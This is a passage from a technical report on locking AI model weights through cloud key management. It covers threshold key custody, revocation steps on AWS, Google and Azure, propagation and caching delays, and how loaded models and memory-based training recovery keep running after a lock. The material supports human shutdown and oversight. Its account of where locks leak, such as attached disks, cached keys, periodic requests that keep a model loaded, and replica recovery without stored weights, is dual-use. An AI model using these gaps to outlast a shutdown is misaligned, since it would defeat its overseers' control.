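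Google Cloud's dedicated HSM can require several administrators to approve each major operation. For example, five administrators might run it, with three approvals needed. To disable the HSM, one administrator submits a proposal, three sign it with their control keys, and someone then carries out the operation. The proposal expires if these steps aren't finished within 24 hours. Enabling the HSM again takes another three approvals.

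Locking a model can take a different number of key holders than unlocking it. If n holders each have one share of the key and every use requires k shares, it takes n − k + 1 holders to lock the model by withholding their shares. In a 3-of-5 scheme that is three, because if only two refuse, the other three can still unlock the model. In a 5-of-5 scheme it is one. AWS's double encryption works like a 2-of-2 scheme, since both sides must agree to unlock the model and either can lock it. But losing either key destroys the model, whereas a 3-of-5 scheme survives the loss of two shares.

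A voting system can require different numbers of approvals to lock a model's weights and to unlock them. Some businesses make locking hard because they fear an accidental outage more than a slow response. ServiceNow's *Quorum Control Policy*, for a business-software service, gives an example in which withdrawing a customer's key takes four approvals out of five. An AI emergency calls for something closer to the reverse, with few approvals needed to lock the weights and more to unlock them.

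Suppose the five holders are the developer, the cloud provider, a regulator, an outside evaluator and an independent trustee, and that unlocking takes three of them. Each has a 90% chance of responding within ten minutes, and a 1% chance each year of wrongly voting to lock because of error, intrusion or pressure. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the holders act independently of one another.

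| Votes needed to lock | Chance that enough holders respond in ten minutes | Yearly chance that enough holders vote wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 91.9% | Negligible |

Requiring two key holders to vote to lock the weights and three to unlock them seems like a reasonable tradeoff. A single compromised holder could do neither. Destroying the key should take more votes than unlocking the weights, perhaps four, because no later vote can reverse it.

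Thresholds can be weaker than they look. Microsoft's Managed HSM uses Shamir's method to protect its recovery file, with up to ten people in the quorum. But Microsoft says a single user with the administrator role can download a new copy of that file under a new set of keys. That user could presumably create all the new keys alone, which is why Microsoft recommends alerts on such downloads.

Attackers can also gradually compromise a group of key holders. *SoK* (Aikebaier, 2026), a study of erasing data on public ledgers by destroying keys, models an attacker who coerces some of the holders and collects leaked information across key rotations. For Shamir's method, the proven upper limit on the attacker's chance of success rises with the number of rotations.

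### Proposals for shared custody of weights

Researchers have proposed giving outsiders a say over AI models this way, mostly using technology less mature than a cloud KMS. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and a third party or international body issues the decryption keys. Several parties might have to authorise a release jointly. The paper presents this as a way to delay or control deployment, but acknowledges that it wouldn't prevent misuse within the developer's organisation after training.

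*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. According to the paper, this probably would not survive a physical attack on the chips without substantial hardening. The paper also describes splitting the weights so that an internationally monitored data centre runs a small but essential part of the model, such as one layer. That centre could stop the model by switching off its part.

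The idea of dividing a model is older. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) used image classifiers and game-playing agents to test how much training someone with only part of a network would need to restore its original performance. The difficulty depended more on the type and location of the missing parameters than on their number, and it was greater for the agents. They concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive. Splitting still protects a model less well than encryption, because a party with most of the weights can try to retrain the rest, while a missing 256-bit key can't be approximated.

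*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reviews methods that would let several parties run a model together without any of them seeing all the weights. One method splits each parameter into shares, and another computes directly on encrypted numbers. Even the best versions it found made models run about a hundred times slower. Keeping root keys in a KMS avoids this slowdown because the machine decrypts the weights before running the model, but the key holders then have no direct control over the model while it runs.

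Other critics object to the power itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments could use controls built into AI chips to suppress commercial competitors or deny computing to political opponents. It cites Vipra's 2024 argument that such controls tend to spread beyond their original purpose, and Heim's argument that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using the chips. These arguments concern hardware, but a developer might similarly avoid a cloud or country where a regulator could lock its models.

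The paper concludes that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over enforcement. A threshold scheme can meet that condition if the key holders are independent of one another. Five holders in one country, for example, could all receive the same court order.

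## Revoking the key, and how soon stored copies become unreadable

Locking a model takes only a few commands, no matter who holds the root key, and the KMS usually starts refusing new requests within a minute. But cloud services keep unwrapped data keys in memory to save time and money. As a result, an encrypted file can stay readable for minutes or hours after revocation, and an encrypted disk can stay readable as long as it remains attached to a running machine.

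### Six ways to revoke a key

These actions are listed roughly in the order an owner would use them, starting with the narrowest and easiest to undo. AWS supports all six, and other large providers have equivalents of most.

1. Remove permission to use the key. The owner edits the key's policy, or the permissions of particular accounts, so that the KMS refuses their requests. This can cut off one research account while the machines that serve customers carry on.
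2. Revoke grants. A grant is a separate permission attached to a key, and AWS's own services often rely on one to use the key on a customer's behalf. Removing a permission elsewhere leaves the grants in place, so a disk or storage service might still be able to unwrap data keys.
3. Disable the key. The KMS then refuses to unwrap anything with it, whoever sends the request.
4. Disconnect the external key store or switch off its proxy, if the root key is outside AWS. Either action stops every key in the store.
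5. Delete imported key material, if the owner supplied the key. AWS removes its copy on demand.
6. Schedule the key for deletion. The key stops working, and AWS destroys it after a waiting period.

In the first hours of an emergency, disabling a key blocks everything that scheduling its deletion would, without starting a countdown to losing the model. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* recommends disabling as the safer choice because it is easy to undo. Deleting imported key material is no faster than disabling the key, but an intruder can't undo it without the original key.

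The security company Plerion (2024) tested removing permission on a small test file stored in S3, Amazon's file storage service. It added a rule to the key's policy that denied decryption to everyone, then tried to download the file. The download failed with an "access denied" error, and S3 didn't supply an encrypted version instead. The rule covered only decryption, so an administrator, or an intruder using an administrator's account, could still edit the policy and remove the rule. The owner should therefore also stop any account that an intruder may control from editing the policy or re-enabling the key.

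An emergency script has to issue its commands in an order that AWS will accept. According to AWS, an owner can edit a key's policy and revoke its grants whatever state the key is in, but can disable the key only in some states. AWS rejects the disable command if the owner has already deleted the imported material or scheduled the key for deletion. That rejection is harmless because the key no longer works. AWS also rejects the command briefly while the owner is changing the primary region of a key used in several regions. The key still decrypts during that change, so removing permissions would be the better way to stop it. Nobody can create new grants for a disabled key.

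Disabling a key blocks reading but may not stop someone from deleting the encrypted files. On Azure's Blob Storage, attempts to read, copy or write a file fail with error 403 after the owner disables the key. Microsoft doesn't include deleting a file in its list of operations that fail, and it says that operations not on the list may proceed. An intruder could presumably still delete the locked checkpoints, so an owner who wants the model back needs separate protection against deletion.

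Azure customers also have to disable the right version of the key. Azure Storage checks for a new version only once a day, and Microsoft tells customers to wait 24 hours after rotating a key before disabling the old version. If an owner rotates a key in the morning and disables only the new version that afternoon, the storage account may still be using the old one, in which case its data would remain readable. An emergency script should disable every version.

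According to AWS's *Disconnect an external key store*, an owner who keeps keys outside AWS can disable them quickly but only one at a time, or disconnect the whole store, which takes about five minutes and makes every key in it unavailable. A script could probably disable four keys in less time, but disconnecting is safer if staff aren't sure which keys a model depends on. AWS allows ten such stores per account in each region, so a developer could keep its models' keys in a separate store and disconnect it without locking its logs.

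The outside holder can switch off the proxy without waiting for AWS to act, so new requests should fail at once. If the holder disables or deletes the external key, AWS still lists its half of the key in the same state as before, even though every attempt to use it fails. This can confuse staff monitoring the key from AWS.

### Propagation delay

After a key is disabled, any KMS server that hasn't yet received the change can still use the key to unwrap data keys. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* says that changes typically spread in less than a few seconds but sometimes take several minutes.

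Disabling a key takes effect more slowly on Google Cloud. According to Google's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, the key typically remains usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Google refers customers to its service-status dashboard for such delays, so a team locking a model there should check the dashboard as well as the key. The Russian provider Yandex Cloud allows up to three hours for the same change.

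Enabling a key takes effect immediately at both Google and Yandex, but disabling one can take longer. This is plausibly because servers check the central record before refusing a request but rely on a recent copy when accepting one. The difference helps an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. If the owner disables a key at noon, it might keep working until 12:01. If the intruder re-enables it at 12:02, it works again immediately, and the owner faces another delay after disabling it a second time.

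If owners need to block someone while the key's disabled state is still spreading, Google advises them to remove permission to use the key as well. *Cloud KMS resource consistency* says that permission changes take effect within seconds. But Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, the guide it refers readers to for details, says that an edited policy typically takes two minutes to take effect and may take seven minutes or longer. The slower figures are safer to plan with because they come from the permission system's own documentation. If they are right, removing permission usually takes longer than disabling the key.

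It still makes sense to both disable the key and remove permission to use it, because either change is enough to block a request. A server starts refusing requests as soon as the first of the two changes reaches it. Usually that is the disabling, which takes a minute or less. On a day when disabling takes four hours, removing permission should reduce the delay to a few minutes, unless the same fault slows both systems.

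The speed of a permission change also depends on how the owner gave the permission. If accounts received it through a group, removing them from the group typically takes several minutes to take effect and can take hours. Google notes that removals generally spread more slowly than additions, and that changes to nested groups are slower still. An owner who may need to revoke access quickly should give the permission to each account directly. The owner must also revoke access for the service accounts that Google's disks and other products use to reach the key, because blocking only the engineers would leave those products able to unwrap data keys.

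Yandex also recommends revoking permissions when speed matters. With a possible three-hour wait for disabling, that advice is more important there than at AWS.

### Cached data keys

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that disabling a root key doesn't affect the data keys under it until something next needs the root key, so a cached data key keeps working after a revocation. Switching off an external proxy doesn't stop the cached key either.

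The propagation delay and the cache lifetime add up. Suppose a revocation takes time *p* to reach the last KMS server, and a service caches data keys for up to time *c*. In the worst case, the service gets the data key from that server just before the revocation reaches it, and can keep reading the file until *p* + *c* after the revocation. With a one-minute propagation delay and a five-minute cache, that is six minutes.

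Providers cache keys mainly to reduce the number of requests to the KMS. S3 normally sends the KMS a request for every read of an encrypted file. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes an option that can cut the cost of these requests by up to 99 percent. With this option, S3 obtains a short-lived key for a whole bucket (a container for stored files), caches it, and uses it in place of the root key. Reads using this key don't call the KMS or check the root key's policy, so they continue after the owner has disabled the root key and removed permission to use it. AWS says the cached key lasts a few minutes.

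S3 fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester, and counts different roles or accounts as different requesters. An intruder who steals a role after the weights are locked therefore can't rely on a key that S3 cached for another requester. The owner can also withdraw permission to read the bucket, which S3 checks separately from permission to use the root key.

A developer could leave bucket keys switched off wherever it stores weights. AWS designed bucket keys for customers with millions or billions of files, and a model fills far fewer. The extra cost may still be noticeable, because software often downloads a large file in pieces, and each piece is a separate request with its own key check. A 2-terabyte file downloaded in 100-megabyte pieces takes 20,000 requests. These frequent checks also make the lock fast, because a download that was half finished when the owner disabled the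 key would fail at the next piece.

Disks hold their data keys for much longer. When a customer attaches an encrypted volume from EBS, AWS's disk service, to a virtual machine, AWS unwraps the volume's data key and loads it into Nitro, the hardware that encrypts everything going to and from the disk. Disabling the root key has no immediate effect on the disk or the machine, because the data key stays in Nitro until someone detaches the volume. The next attempt to attach the volume then fails. A machine that runs for three months after a revocation could therefore read weights from its disk throughout, and so could an intruder logged in to it.

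A database might hold the inventory of a model's copies. AWS says that its DynamoDB database caches a table's key in memory and refreshes it every five minutes on each active connection. After the owner disables the root key, the table becomes inaccessible, and AWS emails the customer as soon as it detects the problem. According to AWS's *DynamoDB encryption at rest usage notes*, DynamoDB keeps automatically deleting expired records for another 30 minutes.

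Databricks, a data-analysis platform, also caches the data keys for its customers' notebooks, which are documents that combine code and results. The evidence for how long it keeps them is weaker. On the company's forum, a reply to tj-cycyota in *How long does customer KMS key get cached on each instance?* quotes a passage saying that reads and writes fail when the cache interval ends. The passage gives no number, but the reply adds that the interval is 30 minutes. MoJaMa, a Databricks employee, gives the same figure in *Whats the cache interval DEK when BYOK is used for Notebooks?* Thirty minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate, but not a documented limit.

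AWS says in its KMS FAQ that AWS services that cache data keys keep them for between 5 minutes and 24 hours. That answer is about external keys, but the range probably applies to ordinary customer-managed keys too, because AWS services use the same KMS operations for both. The FAQ doesn't list which services keep keys for the full 24 hours, so it is prudent to assume 24 hours for any AWS service without a published figure.

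The developer's own software may be slower than any of these. The AWS Encryption SDK, a library that encrypts files before they reach the cloud, can cache data keys. According to AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds*, a developer who uses the cache must set a maximum age for each key, but AWS puts no upper limit on it. Two optional thresholds limit how much data a cached key may encrypt, but apparently not how often a machine can use it to decrypt a checkpoint, so the maximum age is the setting that matters for a lock.

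AWS recommends caching keys for the shortest time that still gives a benefit. Engineers have a reason to cache them for longer, because every expiry can set off a burst of requests. AWS describes a "cache stampede", in which many threads of a program find the same entry expired and each calls the KMS separately. Something similar could happen when hundreds of machines load the same model. Coordinating the requests would be better than caching keys for longer, since every extra hour of caching could keep the weights readable for another hour after a revocation.

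| Where the data key is | How long it can keep working | According to |
|---|---|---|
| S3, bucket keys off | Until the next request | AWS |
| S3, bucket keys on | A few minutes | AWS |
| DynamoDB | About five minutes on an active connection | AWS |
| Databricks notebooks | 30 minutes | MoJaMa |
| Azure managed disk | Generally one hour | Microsoft |
| Google Compute Engine disk | Up to seven hours with automatic shutdown, otherwise apparently until someone stops the machine or detaches the disk | Google Cloud |
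| Other AWS services that cache keys | 5 minutes to 24 hours | AWS |
| EBS volume | Until someone detaches it | AWS |
| AWS Encryption SDK | The maximum age set by the developer | AWS |

All these times start when the service last obtained the data key, except those for the Azure and Google disks, which start when the key is revoked.

### Automatic shutdown

Azure and Google can stop a machine when its owner revokes the key to one of its disks. Azure does this automatically, and also does it when a key expires. Microsoft says reading and writing generally start to fail after an hour.

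Google Cloud shuts down a machine after its key is revoked only if the customer has chosen that option, and the shutdown can take up to seven hours. Customers choose it when they create the machine, or in a template for creating many machines, so a developer needs to consider it well before an emergency. Without the option, the machine can presumably still read its disk, as it would on AWS.

Google also lets customers choose what happens when a key is revoked on Cloud Run, a service that runs packaged programs without the customer having to manage machines. Google Cloud's *EncryptionKeyRevocationAction* lists two settings. One prevents new copies of the program from starting, while the other also shuts down the copies already running. A developer would want the shutdown setting for a dangerous model, because otherwise existing copies could keep running indefinitely.

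None of this helps if the machine's disks use a different key. In the earlier invented example, an operations key encrypts the boot disks and a release key encrypts the finished model. A machine that downloaded the model from file storage may have no disk encrypted with the release key, and then disabling that key wouldn't shut the machine down.

A developer on Azure or Google could get around this by attaching a small disk, even an empty one, encrypted under the release key, to every machine that serves the model. Revoking the key should then make the provider stop those machines, and the running model with them. This is an inference from how the two clouds treat disks whose keys have been revoked, and neither company recommends the practice. Disabling the release key by mistake would take down the whole service. The method is also slow, and would mainly be useful as a fallback if staff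 had lost the ability to stop the machines directly.

### A revocation at noon

Suppose a developer stores its trillion-parameter model on each of the three large clouds, both in file storage and on a disk attached to a running machine. At noon a script disables the root keys on all three and removes every account's permission to use them. The table uses the providers' typical figures and assumes that an S3 bucket key lasts five minutes and that the developer chose automatic shutdown at Google.

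| Time | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | KMS refuses new requests within seconds | Some KMS servers still accept requests | Reads from file storage start to fail, after a delay that Microsoft's guide doesn't specify |
| 12:01 | S3 can still use cached bucket keys | KMS refuses new requests | Attached disk still readable |
| 12:05 | Bucket keys have expired and the file in S3 is unreadable | Attached disk still readable | Attached disk still readable |
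| 13:00 | Attached disk still readable | Attached disk still readable | Disk reads generally fail and the machine shuts down |
| 19:00 | Attached disk still readable | Machine has shut down | No further change |
| Noon the next day | Caches in other AWS services have expired, but the attached disk is still readable | No further change | No further change |

The times in the early rows would be later if the changes spread slowly. If AWS took five minutes to spread the change, the file in S3 might stay readable until 12:10. If Google took four hours to spread the disabled state, the permission change would normally still block requests by about 12:07. Yandex might accept requests for a fourth copy until 15:00 if the developer only disabled the key.

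The delay matters most when an intruder is copying the weights. A 10-gigabit connection carries up to 1.25 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a 500-gigabyte, 4-bit version of the model takes just under seven minutes to copy, and the 2-terabyte original takes about 27. An intruder who started copying from S3 at noon could take about 375 gigabytes, three-quarters of the 4-bit version, before the bucket key expired at 12:05. That could be a serious loss, since RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might be dangerous. With bucket keys off, the intruder would have only the few seconds the change usually takes to spread.

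There would be time to copy everything from an attached disk. Even on Azure, which cuts off disks the fastest of the three, an hour is enough to copy both versions with almost half an hour left. The script that disables the keys at noon should therefore also stop the machines or detach their disks, instead of leaving this to automatic shutdown. A limit on how fast data can leave the network, which the draft SL5 standard calls for, would help even if the script failed.

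If the developer encrypted the file before storing it, an intruder who already has the encrypted file and the wrapped data key needs only one successful reply from the KMS, which takes a fraction of a second. After that, revoking or destroying the key can't lock the stolen copy. Even AWS's usual delay of a few seconds may be too long if the intruder still has permission and is sending requests when the owner acts.

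When the provider does the encryption, by contrast, the data key normally stays inside the provider's systems, and the intruder has to keep reading until the copy is complete. Encrypting the file first still keeps careless copies locked. A developer can get both benefits by encrypting the file before storing it in a bucket under a separate root key. An intruder starting from nothing would then have to obtain the data key and finish the download before either lock took effect.

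### Testing the lock

Published figures describe typical delays, and some services have none, so a team that intends to rely on revocation should measure its own. It can do this without interrupting a real model by filling a file with random data and storing it in the same places as the weights, under a root key used only for the test. The test would go like this:

1. Read the file from an ordinary serving machine, so that each service involved has a chance to cache the data key. Attach a disk holding another copy to a running machine.
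2. Run the emergency script on the test key and record the time.
3. Every few seconds, send a request directly to the KMS to unwrap the file's data key. The last success shows the propagation delay.
4. Over the same period, keep reading the file from the serving machine and the attached disk. The last successful reads show the total delay, including caches.
5. Wait until the longest possible cache has expired, which may take 24 hours for some AWS services. Then start a new machine and try to read the file again.
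6. Check the key's usage log for the refused request.

Each read from the attached disk should cover a different part of the file. Operating systems keep recently read data in memory, so a repeated read could succeed even if the disk had become inaccessible.

The team needs the log because a read can fail for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a network fault or a mistyped file name. AWS CloudTrail records every request to the KMS, including key changes and decryption attempts. Azure customers can monitor key use through Key Vault, which stores their keys. If the log shows that the KMS rejected the request because of the key's state or a missing permission, the team knows that the lock caused the failure.

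If CloudTrail shows no KMS requests after a revocation, it could mean that nobody is reading the weights, or that somebody is reading them with a cached key. S3 reads that use a cached bucket key don't reach the KMS, so CloudTrail has no KMS request to record. MoJaMa describes a similar pattern at Databricks, where a customer might see one request about every 30 minutes. Attempting a fresh read after the longest cache has expired avoids the ambiguity.

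An outside key holder can keep a separate record of requests involving its key. AWS gives each request a unique identifier and passes that identifier to the holder's proxy. The holder can then match the proxy's log to AWS's to check that every request came from the developer's account or from an AWS service acting for it. A request that appears in only one log would need explaining before anyone relied on the lock.

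A few tests give a good estimate of the usual delay but not of the rare long ones. If a team runs 20 tests and never sees a delay of several hours, such delays could still affect about one revocation in seven, at 95% confidence. The emergency script should therefore keep sending unwrap requests after a real revocation too, and alert staff if one succeeds.

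## What happens to models that are already running

The noon revocation in the earlier example made stored files unreadable, but it didn't affect a model that had finished loading at 11:59, because a loaded model no longer reads its file. The model keeps answering requests until something forces the machine to load the weights again, unless Azure or Google shuts the machine down first because its disk key was revoked. A very large training run may have to reload its weights within the hour, while a single server can run for months without doing so.

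### From start-up to the next restart

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the accelerators read the weights from their own memory for every token. The weights in that memory are already decrypted, so the accelerators don't need the key. Keeping the weights encrypted in memory would mean decrypting them on every pass through the model, which *CloakLM* describes as prohibitively slow.

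Suppose a server on AWS runs the 4-bit version of the invented trillion-parameter model. The 500-gigabyte file sits on a disk encrypted under the release key, and the server boots from another disk under the operations key. Its life goes like this:

1. The server boots. The KMS unwraps the boot disk's data key with the operations key.
2. The server attaches the disk that holds the weights. As AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* describes, this is when the KMS unwraps the disk's data key, so this step needs the release key.
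3. The server reads the file. The Nitro hardware decrypts the data with the data key it now holds, and the operating system places the result in ordinary memory.
4. The serving software copies the weights into accelerator memory.
5. The model answers requests, perhaps for months.
6. Something restarts, such as the serving program or the whole machine.

If the owner disables the release key before the second step, the model never loads. If the owner disables it a minute later, steps three to five go ahead as usual. The sixth step depends on what restarts. If only the serving program crashes, the disk stays attached and the program can read the file again.

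A restarted model may not need to read its weights from the disk, because the file may still be in the page cache, the memory where an operating system keeps recently read data. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, studied a cluster of 504 GPUs used to train a large language model. Some restarted jobs appeared to reuse data that an earlier job had left in the page cache. If the cloud provider encrypts the disk, data in the page cache is already decrypted.

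If the developer encrypts the file before storing it, the lock is stricter because the page cache holds only the encrypted version. A restarted program then has to request the data key from the KMS again, unless the developer's software has cached it.

| Event | Needs the release key if AWS encrypts the disk | Needs the release key if the developer encrypts the file |
|---|---|---|
| First load | Yes | Yes |
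| Answering requests | No | No |
| Serving program restarts | No | Yes, unless the machine has cached the data key |
| Machine reboots with the disk still attached | Apparently not | Yes |
| New machine, or disk detached and reattached | Yes | Yes |

The reboot entry in the middle column is inferred from AWS's statement that the data key stays in Nitro as long as the disk is attached.

### What hosted services do with a loaded model

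Many companies fine-tune or import a model on a service run by OpenAI, Microsoft or AWS, which stores the weights and runs them on request. The customer can control the root key but can't switch off the machines, so what happens to a loaded copy after the key is revoked or destroyed depends on how the provider built the service.

OpenAI lets business customers protect their data with a root key in their own cloud KMS. It tells customers who revoke the key to wait one hour for its caches to expire and then test the result. At that point, API customers lose access to their earlier fine-tuned models, batch files and stored responses. An administrator can check immediately whether OpenAI has processed the revocation by sending a validation request, but the revocation may still take up to an hour to take effect.

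OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to copies of fine-tuned weights already in memory. It may remove them from its accelerators, or leave them there and refuse requests to use them. Both protect equally against misuse through the API, but an intruder inside OpenAI's systems could copy weights left in memory.

Microsoft also offers fine-tuned OpenAI models through Azure. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, a guide from about 2024, revoking the key prevents customers from fine-tuning new models or deploying ones they have already fine-tuned. Models they deployed earlier "continue to operate and serve traffic until those deployments are deleted". A customer who only revoked the key could leave a dangerous model running indefinitely. The customer can delete the deployments through the same API, so an emergency script for Azure should include that command.

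The script should also lock the stored model by disabling its key in Azure's key vault, not by disabling the confusingly named "customer-managed keys" setting in the AI service. Disabling that setting moves the data to a key that Microsoft manages, which takes it out of the customer's control.

For models that customers import into Bedrock, AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* says that after a revocation the service "won't be able to access the imported model". It doesn't specify whether this applies to a copy already in accelerator memory. The way Bedrock manages these models suggests that the service might still be able to access such a copy, at least at first.

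Bedrock removes an imported model from its hardware after it goes unused for a while, typically an hour, and loads it again at the next request. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot the ModelNotReadyException error when I use imported models* advises customers who want to avoid this delay to keep the model loaded by sending it a short request every 30 to 50 minutes. Bedrock also adds and removes running copies as demand changes, according to AWS's *Calculate the cost of running a custom model*. Each new copy presumably needs the key, because Bedrock has to read the stored weights to make it.

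If so, a revoked model that nobody uses would stop running after about an hour, while a busy one might keep its existing copies running but gain no new ones. An intruder with permission to call the model could keep a copy loaded by sending regular requests. The owner should therefore withdraw permission to call the model as well as to use the key.

Bedrock has an extra check for models that customers fine-tune on the service. It stores a small piece of encrypted data beside the model and, according to AWS, decrypts it to confirm that an account has access to the key. Accounts that call the model need this access too. If Bedrock runs the check on every call, revoking the key would cut off all callers even while the weights stayed in memory. AWS doesn't say how often the check runs, or what happens to capacity that a customer has already reserved for the model.

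| Service | Stored model after revocation | Copy already loaded | What else the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fine-tuned | Unusable within an hour | Unusable within an hour, but possibly still in memory | Test after an hour |
| Azure OpenAI, fine-tuned | Customers can't deploy it | Keeps serving | Delete every deployment |
| Bedrock, imported | Bedrock can't access it | Not stated | Withdraw permission to call the model |
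| Bedrock, fine-tuned | Bedrock can't access it | Not stated, but a key check may block callers | Withdraw permission to call the model and release reserved capacity |

A customer can settle the unstated cases by deploying a harmless fine-tuned model, revoking its key and sending a request every minute to see when the replies stop. An idle model may behave differently from a busy one, so the customer should repeat the test but wait two hours after revoking the key before sending a request.

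### How fast running copies disappear by themselves

A locked model loses running copies as machines fail, even if nobody stops them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run, or about one every 3.1 hours. The GPUs worked in step, so the failure of a single GPU could force the entire job to restart. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest. But if a restart had to read a locked checkpoint, it would fail and the run would end.

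At a constant failure rate, a run of that size would have a 38% chance of still going three hours after the lock. The chance falls to 14% after six hours and 2% after twelve.

Servers that answer users' requests mostly work independently, so a failure removes one of them and leaves the rest running. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, and had 419 interruptions in 54 days. Spread over those servers, that is 2.7% of servers a week. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 servers would lose about 26 in the first week after a lock and take about six months to shrink by half.

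Large models disappear somewhat faster, because one copy can need several servers. The servers in Lablup's cluster each have about 1.5 terabytes of accelerator memory, too little for the 2-terabyte version of the invented model. A copy spread over two servers stops when either fails. The fleet would therefore lose about 5% of its copies a week, and would still take three months to shrink by half.

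Newer figures are similar to the older Llama 3 ones. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. It also reports one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which implies almost three times as many failures per server, perhaps because a larger cluster has more network equipment that can fail. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 63 servers.

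| Cluster | Average time until a failure | Servers affected per week | Time for an inference fleet to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, up to 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 2.7% | 26 weeks |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 1.6% | 43 weeks |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 4.5% | 15 weeks |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 3.2 days | 3.4% | 20 weeks |

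These calculations assume eight GPUs per server. Because Lablup had only 17 events, its true weekly rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5.5%. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering large inference deployments from hardware failures, cites a lower figure from IBM of 2–5% a month, or roughly 0.5–1.2% a week.

The estimates for inference fleets also assume that each interruption causes one server to lose its weights, that servers answering requests fail as often as servers used for training, and that failures are spread evenly across servers. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a large job. If failures are that concentrated, a fleet would lose its unreliable servers early and then shrink more slowly.

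Planned restarts can shorten the time a model keeps running after the lock. A company that rebuilt every server once a month to update its software would lose all its running copies within a month. But someone who wanted the model to survive could put off the updates, so an owner shouldn't rely on planned restarts.

These figures suggest that a huge training run that depends on stored checkpoints would probably stop on the day of the lock. A small one might not, since Lablup's longest job ran for 9.3 days. In an inference fleet, failures would come too slowly to help in an emergency, whichever failure rate is right.

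A small training run might stop sooner, when it next tries to save a checkpoint. The KMS won't issue new data keys under a disabled root key, so a run that stores each checkpoint as a new encrypted file in S3 would fail to save the next one, unless S3 still had a cached bucket key. Checkpoints on Lablup's cluster were usually about 2.2 hours apart. A failed save might not end the run, since some training software might only log an error and continue. Saving to a disk that is already attached would still work.

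### Recovery from other machines' memory

The training estimates assume that a run reads its checkpoint from storage after each failure. Developers increasingly avoid this because it is slow. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, such a cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time.

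Weights can be fetched faster from the memory of machines that are still running. *Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a research system unrelated to Google's models, saved a checkpoint to memory at every training step without slowing the run. The overhead can be higher when the work is divided in other ways. *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (2023) tested existing snapshot methods on 96 GPUs and found an overhead of 1% for a simple arrangement and 22% for a larger model split in several ways at once. The paper proposed a system with lower overhead for such cases.

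Meta's newer method goes further. Salpekar and colleagues train 10 to 20 complete replicas of the model side by side, each on thousands of GPUs. At the end of every step, the replicas exchange gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights. Recovery from a failed GPU works as follows:

1. The replica that contains the failed GPU drops out, and the others carry on training.
2. A spare machine takes the place of the broken one, and the replica restarts with random numbers instead of weights.
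3. GPUs in a healthy replica write their weights and optimizer data to ordinary memory, and the recovering GPUs download them over the network.
4. The recovering replica contributes a gradient of zero to the current step. When all the replicas apply the combined gradient, they have the same weights again.

This procedure doesn't need a stored copy of the weights, so disabling the root key wouldn't interrupt it. The run reads a stored checkpoint only if the whole system has to reboot. On 98,000 GPUs, the procedure cut the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80%.

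AWS sells something similar, so the technique isn't confined to the laboratory. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025) describes a service that automatically replaces faulty machines and sends the replacements the current state from healthy accelerators. According to AWS's *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, the company trained its latest Nova models this way on tens of thousands of accelerators.

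On AWS, the stored checkpoint remains a fallback. According to AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training*, the software recovers from other machines if it can, and reads from storage if it can't or if the attempt fails. A failure of several machines at once may force the whole job to restart. AWS also lists permanent hardware faults as a cause of such restarts, although the same guide elsewhere describes healthy machines sending the model's state to replacements. It is therefore hard to predict whether a locked run there would end at the first broken GPU or survive hundreds of them.

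The largest training runs fail most often, so they should be the quickest to stop after a lock. But they also benefit most from recovery through memory, and a run that recovers this way might continue until someone stopped it or training finished. An owner needs to know how each run recovers from failures before relying on the lock to stop it.

Partial shutdowns may not work on these systems either. AWS's elastic training, introduced alongside checkpointless training, lets a job shrink when it loses machines and grow when others become free. If staff switched off half the machines, the job could continue on the rest. If the switched-off machines became available again, the job could expand back onto them, and with recovery from memory they might get the weights without a key.

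A developer could make the run depend on storage again by encrypting something else it needs. Meta's system, for example, writes a small file at every step to record which training data each GPU has reached, and a recovering replica reads that file from storage. If the file were encrypted with the training key, disabling the key would block the next recovery and perhaps also the next write, which would come about 20 seconds later. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the run would continue if the software ignored the error. Encrypting the training data would be less reliable. Lablup's machines loaded their data into the page cache in the first 25 minutes and then read almost nothing from storage.

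Inference fleets could also copy weights from one server's memory to another's, and more easily than training runs could, because the weights don't change. A new server could then join a locked fleet. An owner could prevent this by requiring each new server to obtain the data key from the KMS before another server sends it the weights.

### Locking first, then stopping the machines

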